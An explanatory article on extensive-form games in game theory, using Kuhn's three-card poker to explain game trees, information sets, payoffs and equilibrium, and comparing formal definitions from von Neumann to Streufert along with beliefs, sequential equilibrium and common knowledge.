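# Extensive-form games: how a tree represents players, chance, information and payoffs

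## What is an extensive-form game, and where did the idea come from?

An extensive-form game is a mathematical description of a situation in which several decision-makers (the players) act in some order. Chance events may occur between their actions, and players may not know everything that has already happened. Game theorists use extensive-form games to study chess, poker, auctions, negotiations and competition between firms. The game is usually drawn as a tree. It starts at one point, and each available action leads along a branch to another point. Where the branches end, the game is over and each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player.

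The other standard description is the strategic form, a table in which each row is a complete plan for one player, each column is a complete plan for the other, and the cells hold the payoffs. This works well for rock-paper-scissors, where both players choose once, at the same moment. A card game can also be written this way, but the table doesn't show who moved first, who held which card or what either player learned during play. Selten (2001), in *Die konzeptionellen Grundlagen der Spieltheorie einst und jetzt*, a comparison of early and modern game theory, calls the extensive form the most detailed description of a game. It specifies who must decide what, at which point and with what information, when the game ends, and what each player then gets.

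### A poker game with three cards

The mathematician Harold Kuhn wanted a version of poker small enough to solve completely by hand. Real poker has 2,598,960 possible hands. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduced the game to two players and three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The version now common in teaching, which *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) uses, has a Jack, a Queen and a King instead. Its rules are as follows.

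1. Each player pays an ante (an entry stake) of 1.
2. The dealer shuffles and gives each player one card. Players look at their own card only, and the third card stays out of play.
3. Player 1 either checks, which means staking nothing more, or bets 1.
4. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 either folds and loses the ante, or calls by staking 1 as well.
5. If Player 1 checks, Player 2 may also check or may bet 1. After a bet, Player 1 folds or calls.
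6. Unless somebody has folded, the players compare cards and the higher one wins: 1 if nobody bet, 2 if one player bet and the other called.

An extensive-form description of this game has to specify four things. The first is who moves at each point, which depends on earlier moves because Player 1 gets a second turn only after checking and then facing a bet. The second is what chance does, which here is a shuffle that makes each of the six possible deals equally likely. The third is what the player on move knows, which is their own card and the betting so far, but not the other player's card. The fourth is what each player gets at every possible end of the game.

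Here is the part of the tree after Player 1 is dealt the Queen and Player 2 the Jack. Player 1's payoffs are at the right, and Player 2's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

```
Deal: Queen to Player 1, Jack to Player 2 (probability 1/6)
 |
Player 1 moves
 |-- check --> Player 2 moves
 |              |-- check ................... +1
 |              |-- bet ----> Player 1 moves
 |                             |-- fold ..... -1
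 |                             |-- call ..... +2
 |-- bet ----> Player 2 moves
                |-- fold .................... +1
                |-- call .................... +2
```

The points of a tree are called nodes. The game starts at the root, which in Kuhn's game belongs to chance and has six branches, one for each deal. Terminal nodes are those where the game is over. Exactly one path leads from the root to any given node, so a node represents a whole history, not just a position. Two chess games that reach the same position by different orders of moves are at different nodes, which is one reason the chess tree grows so fast. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, counts 421 nodes after one move by each side.

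A play is a complete path from the root to an end of the tree. Kuhn (2003) complained in *Lectures on the Theory of Games* that everyday English uses "game" both for the rules, as in "the game of checkers", and for a single contest, as in "five games of checkers". French has separate words for these, *un jeu* and *une partie* respectively. Kuhn's poker is one game with thirty plays, five for each deal. Its tree has 55 nodes, made up of the root, 24 nodes where a player decides, and 30 terminal nodes.

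In the deal above, Player 2 has the worse card but wins in one of the five plays, where Player 1 checks, Player 2 bets with the Jack, and Player 1 folds the Queen. This bluff can work only because Player 1 cannot see the other card and so has to choose the same way whether Player 2 holds the Jack or the King. The formalism groups Player 1's decision nodes for these two cases into one information set, a set of nodes that the player on move cannot tell apart. Kuhn's game has twelve information sets, six for each player, and each contains two nodes.

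### Expected value, equilibrium and common knowledge

A player cannot simply pick the largest payoff in the tree, because the result also depends on the deal and the opponent. The deal has a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible result, with the probabilities adding up to 1. With such a distribution, a player can compute an expected value by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the products.

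Take one of the solutions that Kuhn found. Player 1 always checks at first. Facing a bet, Player 1 then folds a Jack, calls with a King, and calls with a Queen one time in three. Player 2 always bets or calls with the King. With the Queen, Player 2 checks after a check and calls a bet one time in three. With the Jack, Player 2 folds to a bet, but after a check bluffs one time in three. Player 1's expected payoffs are then:

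| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Player 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

In the third row, for example, Player 2 checks two times in three, and Player 1 wins 1. Otherwise Player 2 bluffs. Player 1 then calls one time in three, winning 2, and folds two times in three, losing 1, for an average of zero. The six rows add up to −1/3, and since each deal has probability 1/6, Player 1's expected payoff is −1/18. Player 1 therefore loses an average of one unit every eighteen hands by moving first, a disadvantage that Kuhn thought was plausibly due to being forced to take the initiative.

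These two ways of playing form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose Player 1 holds the Queen and faces a bet. Player 2 bets every King and a third of the Jacks, so three bets in four come from a King. Calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of −1, the same as folding. Now suppose Player 2 holds the Jack after a check. Player 1 is equally likely to have the Queen or the King and will call two times in three overall. Bluffing therefore also averages −1, the same as checking and losing the ante. Neither player can do better in these two situations by calling or bluffing at a different rate, and any change elsewhere either makes no difference or loses money.

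John Nash defined equilibrium for any number of players in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), assuming that each participant acts independently and that no coalitions form. A game can have many equilibria (Kuhn's has a whole family of them, which differ in how Player 1 plays), and the definition doesn't guarantee that real players will find one. Selten gives what is probably the best argument for caring about equilibria anyway. If a theory of rational play recommends a single strategy to each player, those strategies must form an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player who expects the others to follow the theory would do better by ignoring it. The argument doesn't show that a rational theory must give each player a single recommendation.

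All of this reasoning also assumes something about what the players know of the game itself. Player 1 works out how often a bet means a King, and for that Player 1 must know the rules and the odds of the deal, must expect Player 2 to know them, must expect Player 2 to expect as much of Player 1, and so on. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the concept in 1969, well after the first trees, but it makes explicit what game theorists had mostly taken for granted. In the standard reading the whole tree is common knowledge, payoffs and chance probabilities included. The actual deal is not. Both players know that there are six equally likely deals, and each knows only half of the one that occurred. (Players who are unsure of the payoffs or the rules seem to fall outside this scheme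 altogether, and John Harsanyi's work of the 1960s brought many such cases back in by treating the doubtful facts as a further move by chance.)

### From von Neumann's list to Kuhn's tree

The mathematician John von Neumann presented the first general definition of a game at a seminar in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. He asked how one of several players must play to get the best result. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001), a historical study, quotes him applying the concept to roulette, chess, baccarat and bridge, and ultimately to any event, considered through its effects on the people who act in it. Émile Borel had written about games earlier in the 1920s, but Kjeldsen argues, mainly from the dates, that von Neumann learned of this work only while reading his page proofs.

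Von Neumann defined a game by listing the number of chance events and free choices, the number of possible outcomes of each, and the probabilities of the chance outcomes. For each free choice, he specified the player who makes it and the earlier events whose results that player knows. He also gave each player a function that converts the complete record of results into that player's gain, with all players' gains adding up to zero.

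He then removed most of this structure by defining a strategy as a complete plan for every situation a player might meet, merging all the chance events into one, and replacing actual gains with expected ones. The result was the strategic form, in which each player picks one plan without knowing the others' choices, and the sequence of moves no longer appears.

The list also handled information poorly, because a player either knew the result of an earlier event or did not. Kuhn's deal fits this badly if it is treated as one event with six outcomes. A player who sees a Queen then knows only that the result was Queen–Jack or Queen–King.

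Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern fixed this in their book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They started from the set of all possible plays and represented information as a partition, a division of that set into non-overlapping blocks. A player knows which block contains the actual play but not which play within the block it is. In Kuhn's poker, Player 1 with a Queen faces a block of ten plays, five for each card that Player 2 may hold. Checking narrows the block to six plays, and betting narrows it to four. In this account, each move reduces the set of plays that can still happen, and the game ends when only one is left.

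This definition is exact but hard to picture. Kuhn turned it into a graph, first in a short note in 1950 and then at length in *Extensive games and the problem of information* (1953). Von Neumann and Morgenstern had drawn trees as illustrations, but Kuhn's 1953 paper defined the game itself as a tree, with information sets marked on its nodes. His definition was also more general. The 1944 version gave all plays the same number of moves, so a short play needed empty moves to fill it out, and a player always knew how many moves had come before. Kuhn's trees can have branches of any length, and a player may not know how many moves have already been made.

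The set picture is still used, and it is equivalent to the tree. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, draws the choice of a restaurant and then a meal both as a tree and as nested boxes around the four possible outcomes. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2005), in *Trees and Extensive Forms*, report that every decision tree, including Kuhn's, can be rewritten without loss as a collection of sets of plays, where each node becomes the set of plays that pass through it.

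In his poker paper, Kuhn used the tree to simplify the description of optimal play. In the strategic form, Player 1 has 27 complete plans and Player 2 has 64, so the full table has 1,728 cells. Kuhn trimmed it to eight rows and four columns and found twelve basic optimal ways for Player 1 to randomise over the remaining plans. He then returned to the tree and described play by the probability of betting at each decision. This reduced Player 1's optimal play from five dimensions to a single free number, the probability of betting a King at the first turn. Player 1 must then bet a Jack a third as often as a King, and the probability of calling with a Queen equals the probability of betting a Jack plus one third.

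Even so, the theory still centred on the table for some time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that the table contained everything essential, and Selten grants that from their standpoint they were right to spend little time on the extensive form. His own 1965 and 1975 work on a stricter notion of equilibrium needed the tree itself.

### Rules with nothing left out

Nash began a kind of game theory that Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe as the theory of games with complete rules. In its central thought experiment, only the players' decisions and chance determine what happens. No auctioneer announces prices, and no axiom requires the result to be efficient or fair. The extensive form is the tool for checking that nothing beyond decisions and chance affects the outcome.

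Drawing a game's tree exposes gaps in its rules. Describing Kuhn's poker as "everyone antes 1, there is one bet, and the higher card wins" leaves open whether Player 1 may still bet after both players have checked. Anyone drawing the tree has to decide, because that node either has a branch for the bet or doesn't. The tree must also account for promises. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought they had to consider agreements that players make outside the game, but under complete rules, if players can bargain or sign a contract, those actions must appear in the tree as moves.

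Complete rules make a game less realistic. Players in the tree of Kuhn's poker cannot read a nervous face, glimpse a card or refuse to pay. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger concede this and compare complete rules to the perfect vacuum in physics, which no laboratory has but which is still useful for studying gravity. They also warn that complete rules, which make clear at every point who can do what, do not guarantee that the players' plans together lead to exactly one result. In a finite tree the plans always do, once the outcomes of the chance moves are fixed, because each decision takes the game one step further from the root until it reaches an end. Exactly one result is no longer guaranteed when players can act at every instant of continuous time.

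## What exactly does the formal definition contain?

A finite extensive-form game has seven components. In the list below, each node is the sequence of actions that leads to it, and nature is player 0. Apart from notation, the list matches one in a University of Edinburgh lecture.

1. A finite set of players, N = {1, …, n}.
2. A finite set H of histories. Each history is a finite sequence of actions. The empty sequence ∅ belongs to H, and H is closed under prefixes: if (a₁, …, aₖ) is in H, so is (a₁, …, aₖ₋₁).
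3. The set Z of terminal histories, which no action extends. At any other history h the available actions are A(h) = {a : (h, a) ∈ H}.
4. A function P that assigns to each non-terminal history whoever moves there, either a player in N or nature.
5. For each h with P(h) = 0, a probability distribution q_h on A(h), so that q_h(a) ≥ 0 for every action and the probabilities add up to 1.
6. For each player i, a partition of the nodes {h : P(h) = i} into information sets, with A(h) = A(h′) whenever h and h′ are in the same set.
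7. For each player i, a payoff function uᵢ from Z to the real numbers. Together these functions put a vector (u₁(z), …, uₙ(z)) at every terminal node.

Item 3 adds no new data, since H already determines Z and A. The closure condition in item 2 makes H a tree. Deleting the last action of a history gives its only immediate predecessor, so a single path runs from any node back to the root ∅. The set {∅, (check, bet)} fails the condition because it contains (check, bet) but not (check).

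The payoffs are numbers, although a ranking of the outcomes is often enough. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) begins with players who only rank the possible outcomes, and introduces payoff functions when players randomise, because they must then compare lotteries.

The formal definition does not include clock times, beliefs or strategies. Game theorists construct strategies afterwards from the information sets. The definition also does not include common knowledge of the tree, which has to be assumed separately.

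Definitions also differ over which parts to list and which to derive. In *The Category Gm for Extensive-Form Games*, Streufert (2021) writes a game as (X, E, ℋ, λ, κ, U): nodes, edges, information sets, an action label for each edge, the player who controls each decision node, and the players' payoff functions. The set of players is derived from κ, so someone who never moves is not a player, whereas the seven-part list allows a player who only collects a payoff. Streufert's six items include no probabilities for nature, so representing Kuhn's poker requires an extra item.

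### Kuhn's poker as a formal object

The letters k, b, f and c stand for check, bet, fold and call, and d stands for a deal, written as two cards with Player 1's first. The set H contains ∅ and nine histories for each deal d: d, dk, db, dkk, dkb, dbf, dbc, dkbf and dkbc. The six deals give 54 histories, and the root ∅ brings the tree to 55 nodes.

| Histories | Number | Who moves | Available actions |
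|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 | Nature | JQ, JK, QJ, QK, KJ, KQ, each with probability 1/6 |
| d | 6 | Player 1 | k, b |
| dk | 6 | Player 2 | k, b |
| db | 6 | Player 2 | f, c |
| dkb | 6 | Player 1 | f, c |
| dkk, dbf, dbc, dkbf, dkbc | 30 | Nobody | none |

Player 1 has six information sets. Three are for the first turn:

- {JQ, JK}, {QJ, QK}, {KJ, KQ}

The other three are for the second turn, after a check and a bet:

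- {JQkb, JKkb}, {QJkb, QKkb}, {KJkb, KQkb}

Player 2's six information sets group nodes by the second card instead. For example, when Player 2 holds a Jack and faces a check, the information set is {QJk, KJk}.

The previous section drew the deal in which Player 1's Queen beats a Jack. When Player 2 holds the King, the payoffs are:

| Terminal node | What happened | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| QKkk | both check | −1 | +1 |
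| QKkbf | check, bet, fold | −1 | +1 |
| QKkbc | check, bet, call | −2 | +2 |
| QKbf | bet, fold | +1 | −1 |
| QKbc | bet, call | −2 | +2 |

The cards affect only the sign of the showdown payoffs, so the three deals in which Player 1 has the higher card share one set of five payoff vectors, and the other three deals share the set above.

The definition specifies the information sets separately because neither the tree nor the payoffs determine them. Farina shows this by varying who may look at which card. If the dealer also tells Player 1 what Player 2 holds, Player 1's six sets split into twelve sets of one node each. If Player 2 may not look at any card, Player 2 has only two sets of six nodes, one after a check and one after a bet. If Player 1 may look at their own card only after deciding to check, all six first-turn nodes merge into one set, while the three second-turn sets stay the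 same. Every version has the same 55 nodes and 30 payoff vectors, but the players face quite different problems.

### Conditions on information sets, and how to break them

Every information set must belong to one player, and every node in it must offer the same actions. In Streufert's notation, if x and y are in one information set, then κ(x) = κ(y) and F(x) = F(y), where F(x) is the set of actions available at x. Players always learn when it is their turn and what they may do then. If either fact differed between two nodes, the player could tell them apart, so the nodes would not belong in one set.

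Suppose a drawing of Kuhn poker includes the information set {QJ, KJk}. Both nodes offer a check or a bet, but Player 1 moves at QJ and Player 2 moves at KJk. If asked to act, Player 1 would know the node is QJ and Player 2 would know it is KJk, so the set describes an uncertainty that neither player has.

Suppose that Player 1, holding the Queen, cannot remember whether this is the first turn or the second. The information set would be {QJ, QK, QJkb, QKkb}. All four nodes belong to Player 1, but the first two offer check and bet while the others offer fold and call, so Player 1 could tell the turns apart by the available actions. The set also causes a problem for pure strategies, which name one action for each information set. If a strategy names "check" here, the game cannot continue from QJkb, where Player 1 cannot check.

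Renaming the actions removes this fault. If "pass" stands for checking or folding and "bet" for betting or calling, Player 1 has the same two options at all four nodes. The merged set now satisfies every item in the list at the start of this section, yet the play QJ–pass–bet–bet goes through it twice. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, point out that the definitions in Kuhn (1953) and Selten (1975) ruled this out by requiring each play to meet an information set at most once. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's 1994 textbook, which made the sequence notation standard, has no such requirement. Game theorists call this situation absentmindedness, and whether a definition allows it affects the theory of strategies.

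Two paths that end in equal payoffs still need separate endpoints, because a tree allows only one path to each node. For example, after the deal QJ, Player 1 wins 1 if both players check and also wins 1 if Player 2 folds to a bet. Drawing a single endpoint for both would give that node two paths. Writing nodes as sequences prevents this mistake, because QJkk and QJbf are different sequences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also required that players always know how many moves have come before. *Trees and Decisions* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2003) describes this as a requirement that all nodes in an information set have the same number of predecessors. Kuhn's poker happens to meet this condition, but the example below does not.

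### Three ways to write down a node

Streufert distinguishes definitions by what kind of object a node is. In Kuhn's graph, a node has no internal structure, and the edges form a separate list. In the style of Osborne and Rubinstein, which Christopher Harris had used in 1985, a node is the sequence of past actions. In the set picture of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger generalised, a node is the set of outcomes that can still occur.

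A small game that Selten published in 1975, nicknamed the "horse" after the shape of its tree, is convenient for translating between the three. In Streufert's story for the game, a student either skips the homework or does it. If the student does it, a dog either eats it or takes a nap. If the dog naps, the game ends. A teacher who receives no homework must excuse or fail the student without knowing whether the student skipped the work or the dog ate it.

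There are five outcomes, which the last column of the table numbers from 1 to 5.

| Situation | Graph | Sequence of actions | Set of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student decides | r | ∅ | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| Teacher decides, homework skipped | v | (skip) | {1, 2} |
| Dog decides | w | (do) | {3, 4, 5} |
| Teacher decides, homework eaten | x | (do, eat) | {4, 5} |
| End: skipped, excused | z₁ | (skip, excuse) | {1} |
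| End: skipped, failed | z₂ | (skip, fail) | {2} |
| End: homework handed in | z₃ | (do, nap) | {3} |
| End: eaten, excused | z₄ | (do, eat, excuse) | {4} |
| End: eaten, failed | z₅ | (do, eat, fail) | {5} |

The graph also needs its eight edges: r→v, r→w, w→x, w→z₃, v→z₁, v→z₂, x→z₄ and x→z₅. Each node's sequence lists, in order, the actions on the edges from the root to that node. Its set contains all the terminal histories that begin with that sequence.

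We can recover the order of the nodes from their sets by inclusion. One node comes before another if its set contains the other's, and a node's immediate predecessor is the smallest set that strictly contains the node's own set. The immediate predecessor of {4, 5} is {3, 4, 5}, the dog's node.

For a finite game, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger count a collection of sets as a tree in this sense only if the whole set of outcomes is the root, every single outcome is a terminal node, and, whenever two nodes overlap, one contains the other. They call the last condition Trivial Intersection and give the collection {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} as an example that breaks it. Outcome 2 belongs to both smaller nodes although neither comes before the other, so a game that ended in outcome 2 would have to run along two branches at once.

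Actions also become sets of outcomes. In the homework game, "excuse" is {1, 4} and "fail" is {2, 5}. Choosing an action means intersecting it with the current node. A teacher who excuses the student at {4, 5} moves to {4, 5} ∩ {1, 4} = {4}.

The definition then doesn't need to list information sets separately. The teacher's information set consists of the nodes where "excuse" is available, {1, 2} and {4, 5}. These are the last nodes that contain some outcomes in {1, 4} and some outside it. The dog's node {3, 4, 5} also contains both kinds of outcome, but it isn't the last such node because {4, 5} comes after it.

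The old condition about equal actions becomes a condition on these sets. If two of a player's actions are both available at some node, they must be available at exactly the same nodes and must not overlap. A second condition connects actions to the tree. At each node, each combination of choices by those who move there must lead to exactly one next node, and every next node must be reachable by some combination.

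The teacher's nodes are one and two moves from the root, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's old condition would exclude this game. They could have made it fit by adding an empty move after "skip". In Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's set version, the nodes before and after an empty move contain the same outcomes, so they are the same node and this repair is impossible. It is also unnecessary, because their version does not require equal numbers of predecessors.

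### How far the styles agree

Game theorists treated these styles as interchangeable long before the proofs appeared. Kline and Luckraz (2016) showed in *Equivalence between graph based and sequence based extensive form* that Kuhn's graphs and Osborne and Rubinstein's sequences are equivalent, even for infinite games. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger connected outcome sets to what they call simple forms, where nodes are abstract points and each action is a set of nodes.

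This left a gap between the two pairs. In *Equivalences Among Five Game Specifications*, Streufert found that some prominent articles had informally suggested the gap was already closed. Their apparent mistake was to combine a result about trees alone with one about trees with players' choices and information. Streufert supplied the missing proof by linking graphs to simple forms.

He also added a fifth style, in which a node is the unordered set of past actions. When the dog eats the homework, the node is {do, eat}. The order is clear here because the homework must be done before the dog can eat it. In other games, a player's two decisions can come in either order. Streufert proved that the set of actions still determines the order, provided no play meets an information set twice, because another action in the set, such as a chance move that decided who went first, shows which order occurred.

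The five styles are not equally permissive. As Streufert defines them for the comparison, they allow the following:

| | Sets of past actions | Sequences | Graphs | Simple forms | Sets of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One play may meet an information set twice | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Different information sets may share an action | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| A node may offer only one action | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
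| Several players may move at one node | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The "graphs" column describes a modern version of Kuhn's approach without Kuhn's own ban on meeting an information set twice.

Whether information sets share actions is only a matter of naming. If actions are defined as sets of plays, Player 1's "check" with a Jack and "check" with a Queen in Kuhn's poker are different actions, and Player 1 has twelve in total, two for each information set. Adding labels to shared names converts a game to this form. A node with a single action also matters little, since nobody makes a decision there.

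Some definitions let several players move at one node, which contradicts the "one owner" rule. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger apply the information condition to each player separately, so the same node can lie in one of Player 1's information sets and in one of Player 2's. Authors who allow only one mover per node instead put the players in some order and hide the earlier choice from the later player. Streufert regards the difference between the two approaches as only notational, but it may matter more to a reader who cares about the timing of moves.

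Authors disagree substantively about the first row of the table. Streufert calls the styles that exclude repeated visits less general in a substantial sense, though he has also described the loss of generality as very unimportant. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger defend the exclusion, which holds automatically in their framework. If each option in the renamed poker is treated as the set of plays on which the player takes it, the play pass–bet–bet lies in both of Player 1's options. They argue that Player 1 regards this play as possible but could rule it out by not taking one of those options, and they see no reason to regard a play as possible if one can prevent it.

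As it stands, this seems to prove too much, because in ordinary Kuhn poker a player with the Queen can also prevent every play that starts with a bet by checking. The overlap itself is probably the better objection, since it is hard to say what the player is choosing between if taking one option does not exclude the other. Even that shows only that outcome sets describe a forgetful player poorly, not that such players are impossible.

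Each equivalence proof covers one representative of a style, but details vary among authors who use that style. Streufert adds that each translation is justified by its own intuitive appeal, because the literature had no general test of whether a translation is correct. His 2021 paper works towards such a test using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them.

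*Specifying a Game-Theoretic Extensive Form as an Abstract 5-ary Relation* (Streufert, 2021) sets out another format, which puts everything except the payoffs in a single table. Each row lists a player, an information set, a node, an action and the node that follows. Kuhn's poker, with nature as a player, takes 54 rows, one for each edge. One row is (Player 1, {QJ, QK}, QJ, bet, QJb). The condition on equal actions is easy to check by confirming that every node in an information set is paired with every action that appears with that set. Here QJ and QK must each be paired with both check and bet, and if one of those four rows is missing, the table does not describe a game.

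The choice between styles is mostly a matter of convenience. Streufert considers sequences arguably the most popular style, and they suit repeated games, where the same actions are available in every round. Outcome sets fit more naturally with probability theory, where an event is a set of possible outcomes.

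## What does an information set say about a player's knowledge?

On their turn, a player knows which of their information sets the game has reached, but not which node in that set. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Representation of Games*, the player knows that the game has reached one of the nodes in the set and cannot rule out any of them. In Kuhn's poker, Player 1, holding a Queen at the first turn, knows that the deal was QJ or QK, but the rules give no way to tell which.

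The player must therefore act the same way at every node of the set. After checking with the Queen and facing a bet, Player 1 would like to call against the Jack and fold against the King, but must choose the same action, or the same probability of calling, at both nodes.

An information set already reflects inferences that follow from the rules alone. *Information Flows and Memory in Games* (Battigalli and Generoso, 2022) describes a committee whose chair, Ann, can close the matter, pass it to Dave, or consult Bob and Chloe. If Bob and Chloe both vote U, the game ends. If they both vote D, the matter goes to Dave, who gets the same message as if Ann had passed it to him directly. If they disagree, Dave is asked to break the tie. Nobody tells him that Ann consulted the others, but he can work it out because only Bob and Chloe can produce a tie. His information set when he is asked to break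 the tie therefore contains only the two nodes where they disagree.

An information set does not include inferences from the way an opponent plays. If Player 2 never bluffs, Player 1 can infer from a bet after a check that Player 2 holds the King. The node QJkb still belongs to Player 1's information set, because the rules allow Player 2 to bet with a Jack.

### Where beliefs come from

An information set is a list of nodes with no probabilities attached. At the first turn, the probabilities are easy to calculate. The deals QJ and QK each have probability 1/6, so Player 1, holding the Queen, should assign probability 1/2 to each opposing card.

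After a check and a bet, the deal is no longer enough. Let x be the probability that Player 2 bets a King after a check, y the probability that Player 2 bets a Jack, and c the probability that Player 1 checks with the Queen. The game reaches QKkb with probability (1/6)·c·x and QJkb with probability (1/6)·c·y. Bayes' rule divides the first number by the sum of the two, and the common factors cancel:

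Probability of a King = x / (x + y)

Player 1 holds the Queen, so how often Player 2 would bet with it doesn't matter. If μ is the probability that Player 2 has the King, calling has an expected payoff of 2 − 4μ and folding has a payoff of −1, so Player 1 should call when μ is below 3/4 and fold when it is above.

| Player 2 bets a King | Player 2 bets a Jack | Probability of a King | Player 1's best reply |
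|---|---|---|---|
| always | never | 1 | fold |
| always | one time in three | 3/4 | either |
| always | always | 1/2 | call |
| never | always | 0 | call |
| never | never | 0/0, undefined | depends on the belief |

The tree, the information set and the payoffs are the same in all five rows. Only Player 2's strategy changes, and this shifts Player 1's belief from certainty of a King to certainty of a Jack. Beliefs depend on how people play the game, so they are not one of its seven components.

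### Sequential equilibrium

The last row of the table is awkward because Player 1 has to respond to an event that had probability zero. Nash equilibrium gives no guidance there because it compares expected payoffs from the start of the game, and a choice at an information set reached with probability zero does not affect those payoffs.

Suppose the dealer fines Player 1 five units for betting at the first turn. Player 1 then gets at most 2 − 5 = −3 by betting, which is worse than any outcome after a check, so Player 1 always checks. Player 2 could now plan to fold a King to a bet, and the two plans could still form a Nash equilibrium, even though folding a King is a mistake whatever Player 1 holds.

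Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed a stricter test: a player's planned choice at every information set must be part of a best plan for the rest of the game, even at sets the players expect never to reach. Applying this test requires specifying what the player believes at each set. A solution is therefore an assessment, which pairs a strategy for each player with a probability distribution over the nodes of each information set. The game theorist Igal Milchtaich explains that Bayes' rule cannot determine the beliefs at an unreached set, so the standard remedy is to specify them as part of the solution concept.

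Kreps and Wilson do not allow arbitrary beliefs. Their second condition, consistency, works in three steps.

1. Take strategies that give every action a positive probability, so that the game can reach every information set.
2. Compute the beliefs from these strategies by Bayes' rule.
3. Let the strategies approach the equilibrium. The beliefs in the assessment must be the limit of the computed ones.

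In the solution given earlier to Kuhn's original game, without the fine, Player 1 always checks at first, so Player 2 never expects to face a bet. Player 2 still plans to call a bet with the Queen one time in three. At a lower rate Player 1 would gain by bluffing with the Jack, and at a higher rate by betting the King. But Player 2 is willing to mix only if calling and folding are equally good, so Player 2 must believe with probability exactly 3/4 that Player 1 holds the King.

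The belief that Player 1 holds a King with probability 3/4 is consistent. If Player 1 bets a Jack by mistake with a small probability ε and a King with probability 3ε, Bayes' rule gives 3ε/(ε + 3ε) = 3/4, however small ε is. If both mistakes had probability ε, the belief would be 1/2 and Player 2 would always call. Consistency permits both beliefs, but only 3/4 supports the equilibrium.

The condition does restrict how beliefs at different information sets relate to each other, because they must all come from the same mistakes. Suppose Player 1 makes an unexpected bet. If Player 2 would think Player 1 equally likely to hold the King or the Queen when Player 2 has the Jack, and equally likely to hold the Queen or the Jack when Player 2 has the King, then Player 2 must think the King and the Jack equally likely when holding the Queen.

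It is harder to say why a rational player's beliefs should be limits of this kind. Giacomo Bonanno calls consistency a purely technical condition. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that consistent beliefs also have a more natural property, that one can always derive them by Bayes' rule from a single alternative combination of strategies. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this is false. It becomes true if one allows averages over several combinations, but then the strategies that explain the surprise are correlated, although the players are supposed to act independently.

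### Partitions as knowledge

Information sets can also be interpreted without probabilities. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Synchronic information, knowledge and common knowledge in extensive games*, treat nodes as possible states of the world and an event as a set of nodes. A player knows an event at a node if the event contains the player's whole cell there, which is the set of nodes they cannot tell apart from that node.

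When the deal is QJ, both players know that Player 1 does not hold the Jack. This event is {QJ, QK, KJ, KQ}, and it contains both Player 1's cell, {QJ, QK}, and Player 2's cell, {QJ, KJ}. But Player 1 does not know that Player 2 knows it, because the deal might be QK, and then Player 2 would hold the King and think Player 1 might have the Jack.

A fact is common knowledge at a node if it is true at every node reachable through a chain in which some player cannot tell each node from the next. Player 1 cannot tell QJ from QK, Player 2 cannot tell QK from JK, Player 1 cannot tell JK from JQ, Player 2 cannot tell JQ from KQ, and Player 1 cannot tell KQ from KJ. This chain covers all six deals, so only facts that are true of every deal are common knowledge, such as the fact that the players hold different cards.

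This reading assumes that the player reasons very well. A short-sighted Player 1, for example, might confuse neighbouring cards. With a Jack, they think the card may be a Jack or a Queen; with a King, a Queen or a King; and with a Queen, any of the three. These groups overlap, so they don't form a partition. But if Player 1 knew how their eyesight worked, they could deduce more. Having excluded the King but not the Queen, they could reason that a Queen would have left all three cards possible, so the card must be a Jack. Partitions describe players who have made every such deduction. Battigalli and Generoso allow for players who have not, including players whose memory leaves overlapping possibilities like these and players who rule out what actually happened.

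The tree and every player's partition must also be common knowledge, so any doubt about what an opponent can see has to be represented in the tree. Suppose Player 1 suspects that Player 2 has glimpsed Player 1's card, with probability 1/3 (the number used in an exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes). A chance move then determines whether the glimpse occurred. Player 2 has 18 information sets instead of six, because each of the 12 nodes after a glimpse is its own information set, and Player 1's six sets grow from two nodes each to four. The probability of 1/3 must also be common knowledge. Philosophers doubt whether people can attain common knowledge at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* reports, but the standard interpretation of the game requires it.

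### What players know between their turns

The calculation for the deal QJ used Player 2's cell {QJ, KJ}, which the classical definition does not include. Player 1 moves at QJ, so only Player 1 has an information set there. It is natural to add the cell and assume that Player 2 has looked at their card by then, but the tree doesn't specify when they look. Player 2 might pick up the card as soon as it is dealt or only after Player 1 has acted, and both versions have the same 55 nodes and twelve information sets.

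*Problems with the EFG formalism* (Kovarik and Lisy, 2019) compares the classical model, taken literally, to a game in which players wait outside the room. Each player comes in when their turn starts, hears from a referee what they are entitled to know, acts, and leaves.

Battigalli and Bonanno tried to fill in the missing cells. They required that a player's cell match the information set wherever the player moves, that players remember their choices and what they knew, and that players always know how many moves have been made. Several completions usually remain. The most informative one puts two nodes at the same stage into one cell only if a later information set of that player requires them to be together, directly or through a chain of other nodes. In Kuhn's poker, Player 2 looks at the card at once under this completion. The least informative completion puts all six deals into one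 cell for Player 2.

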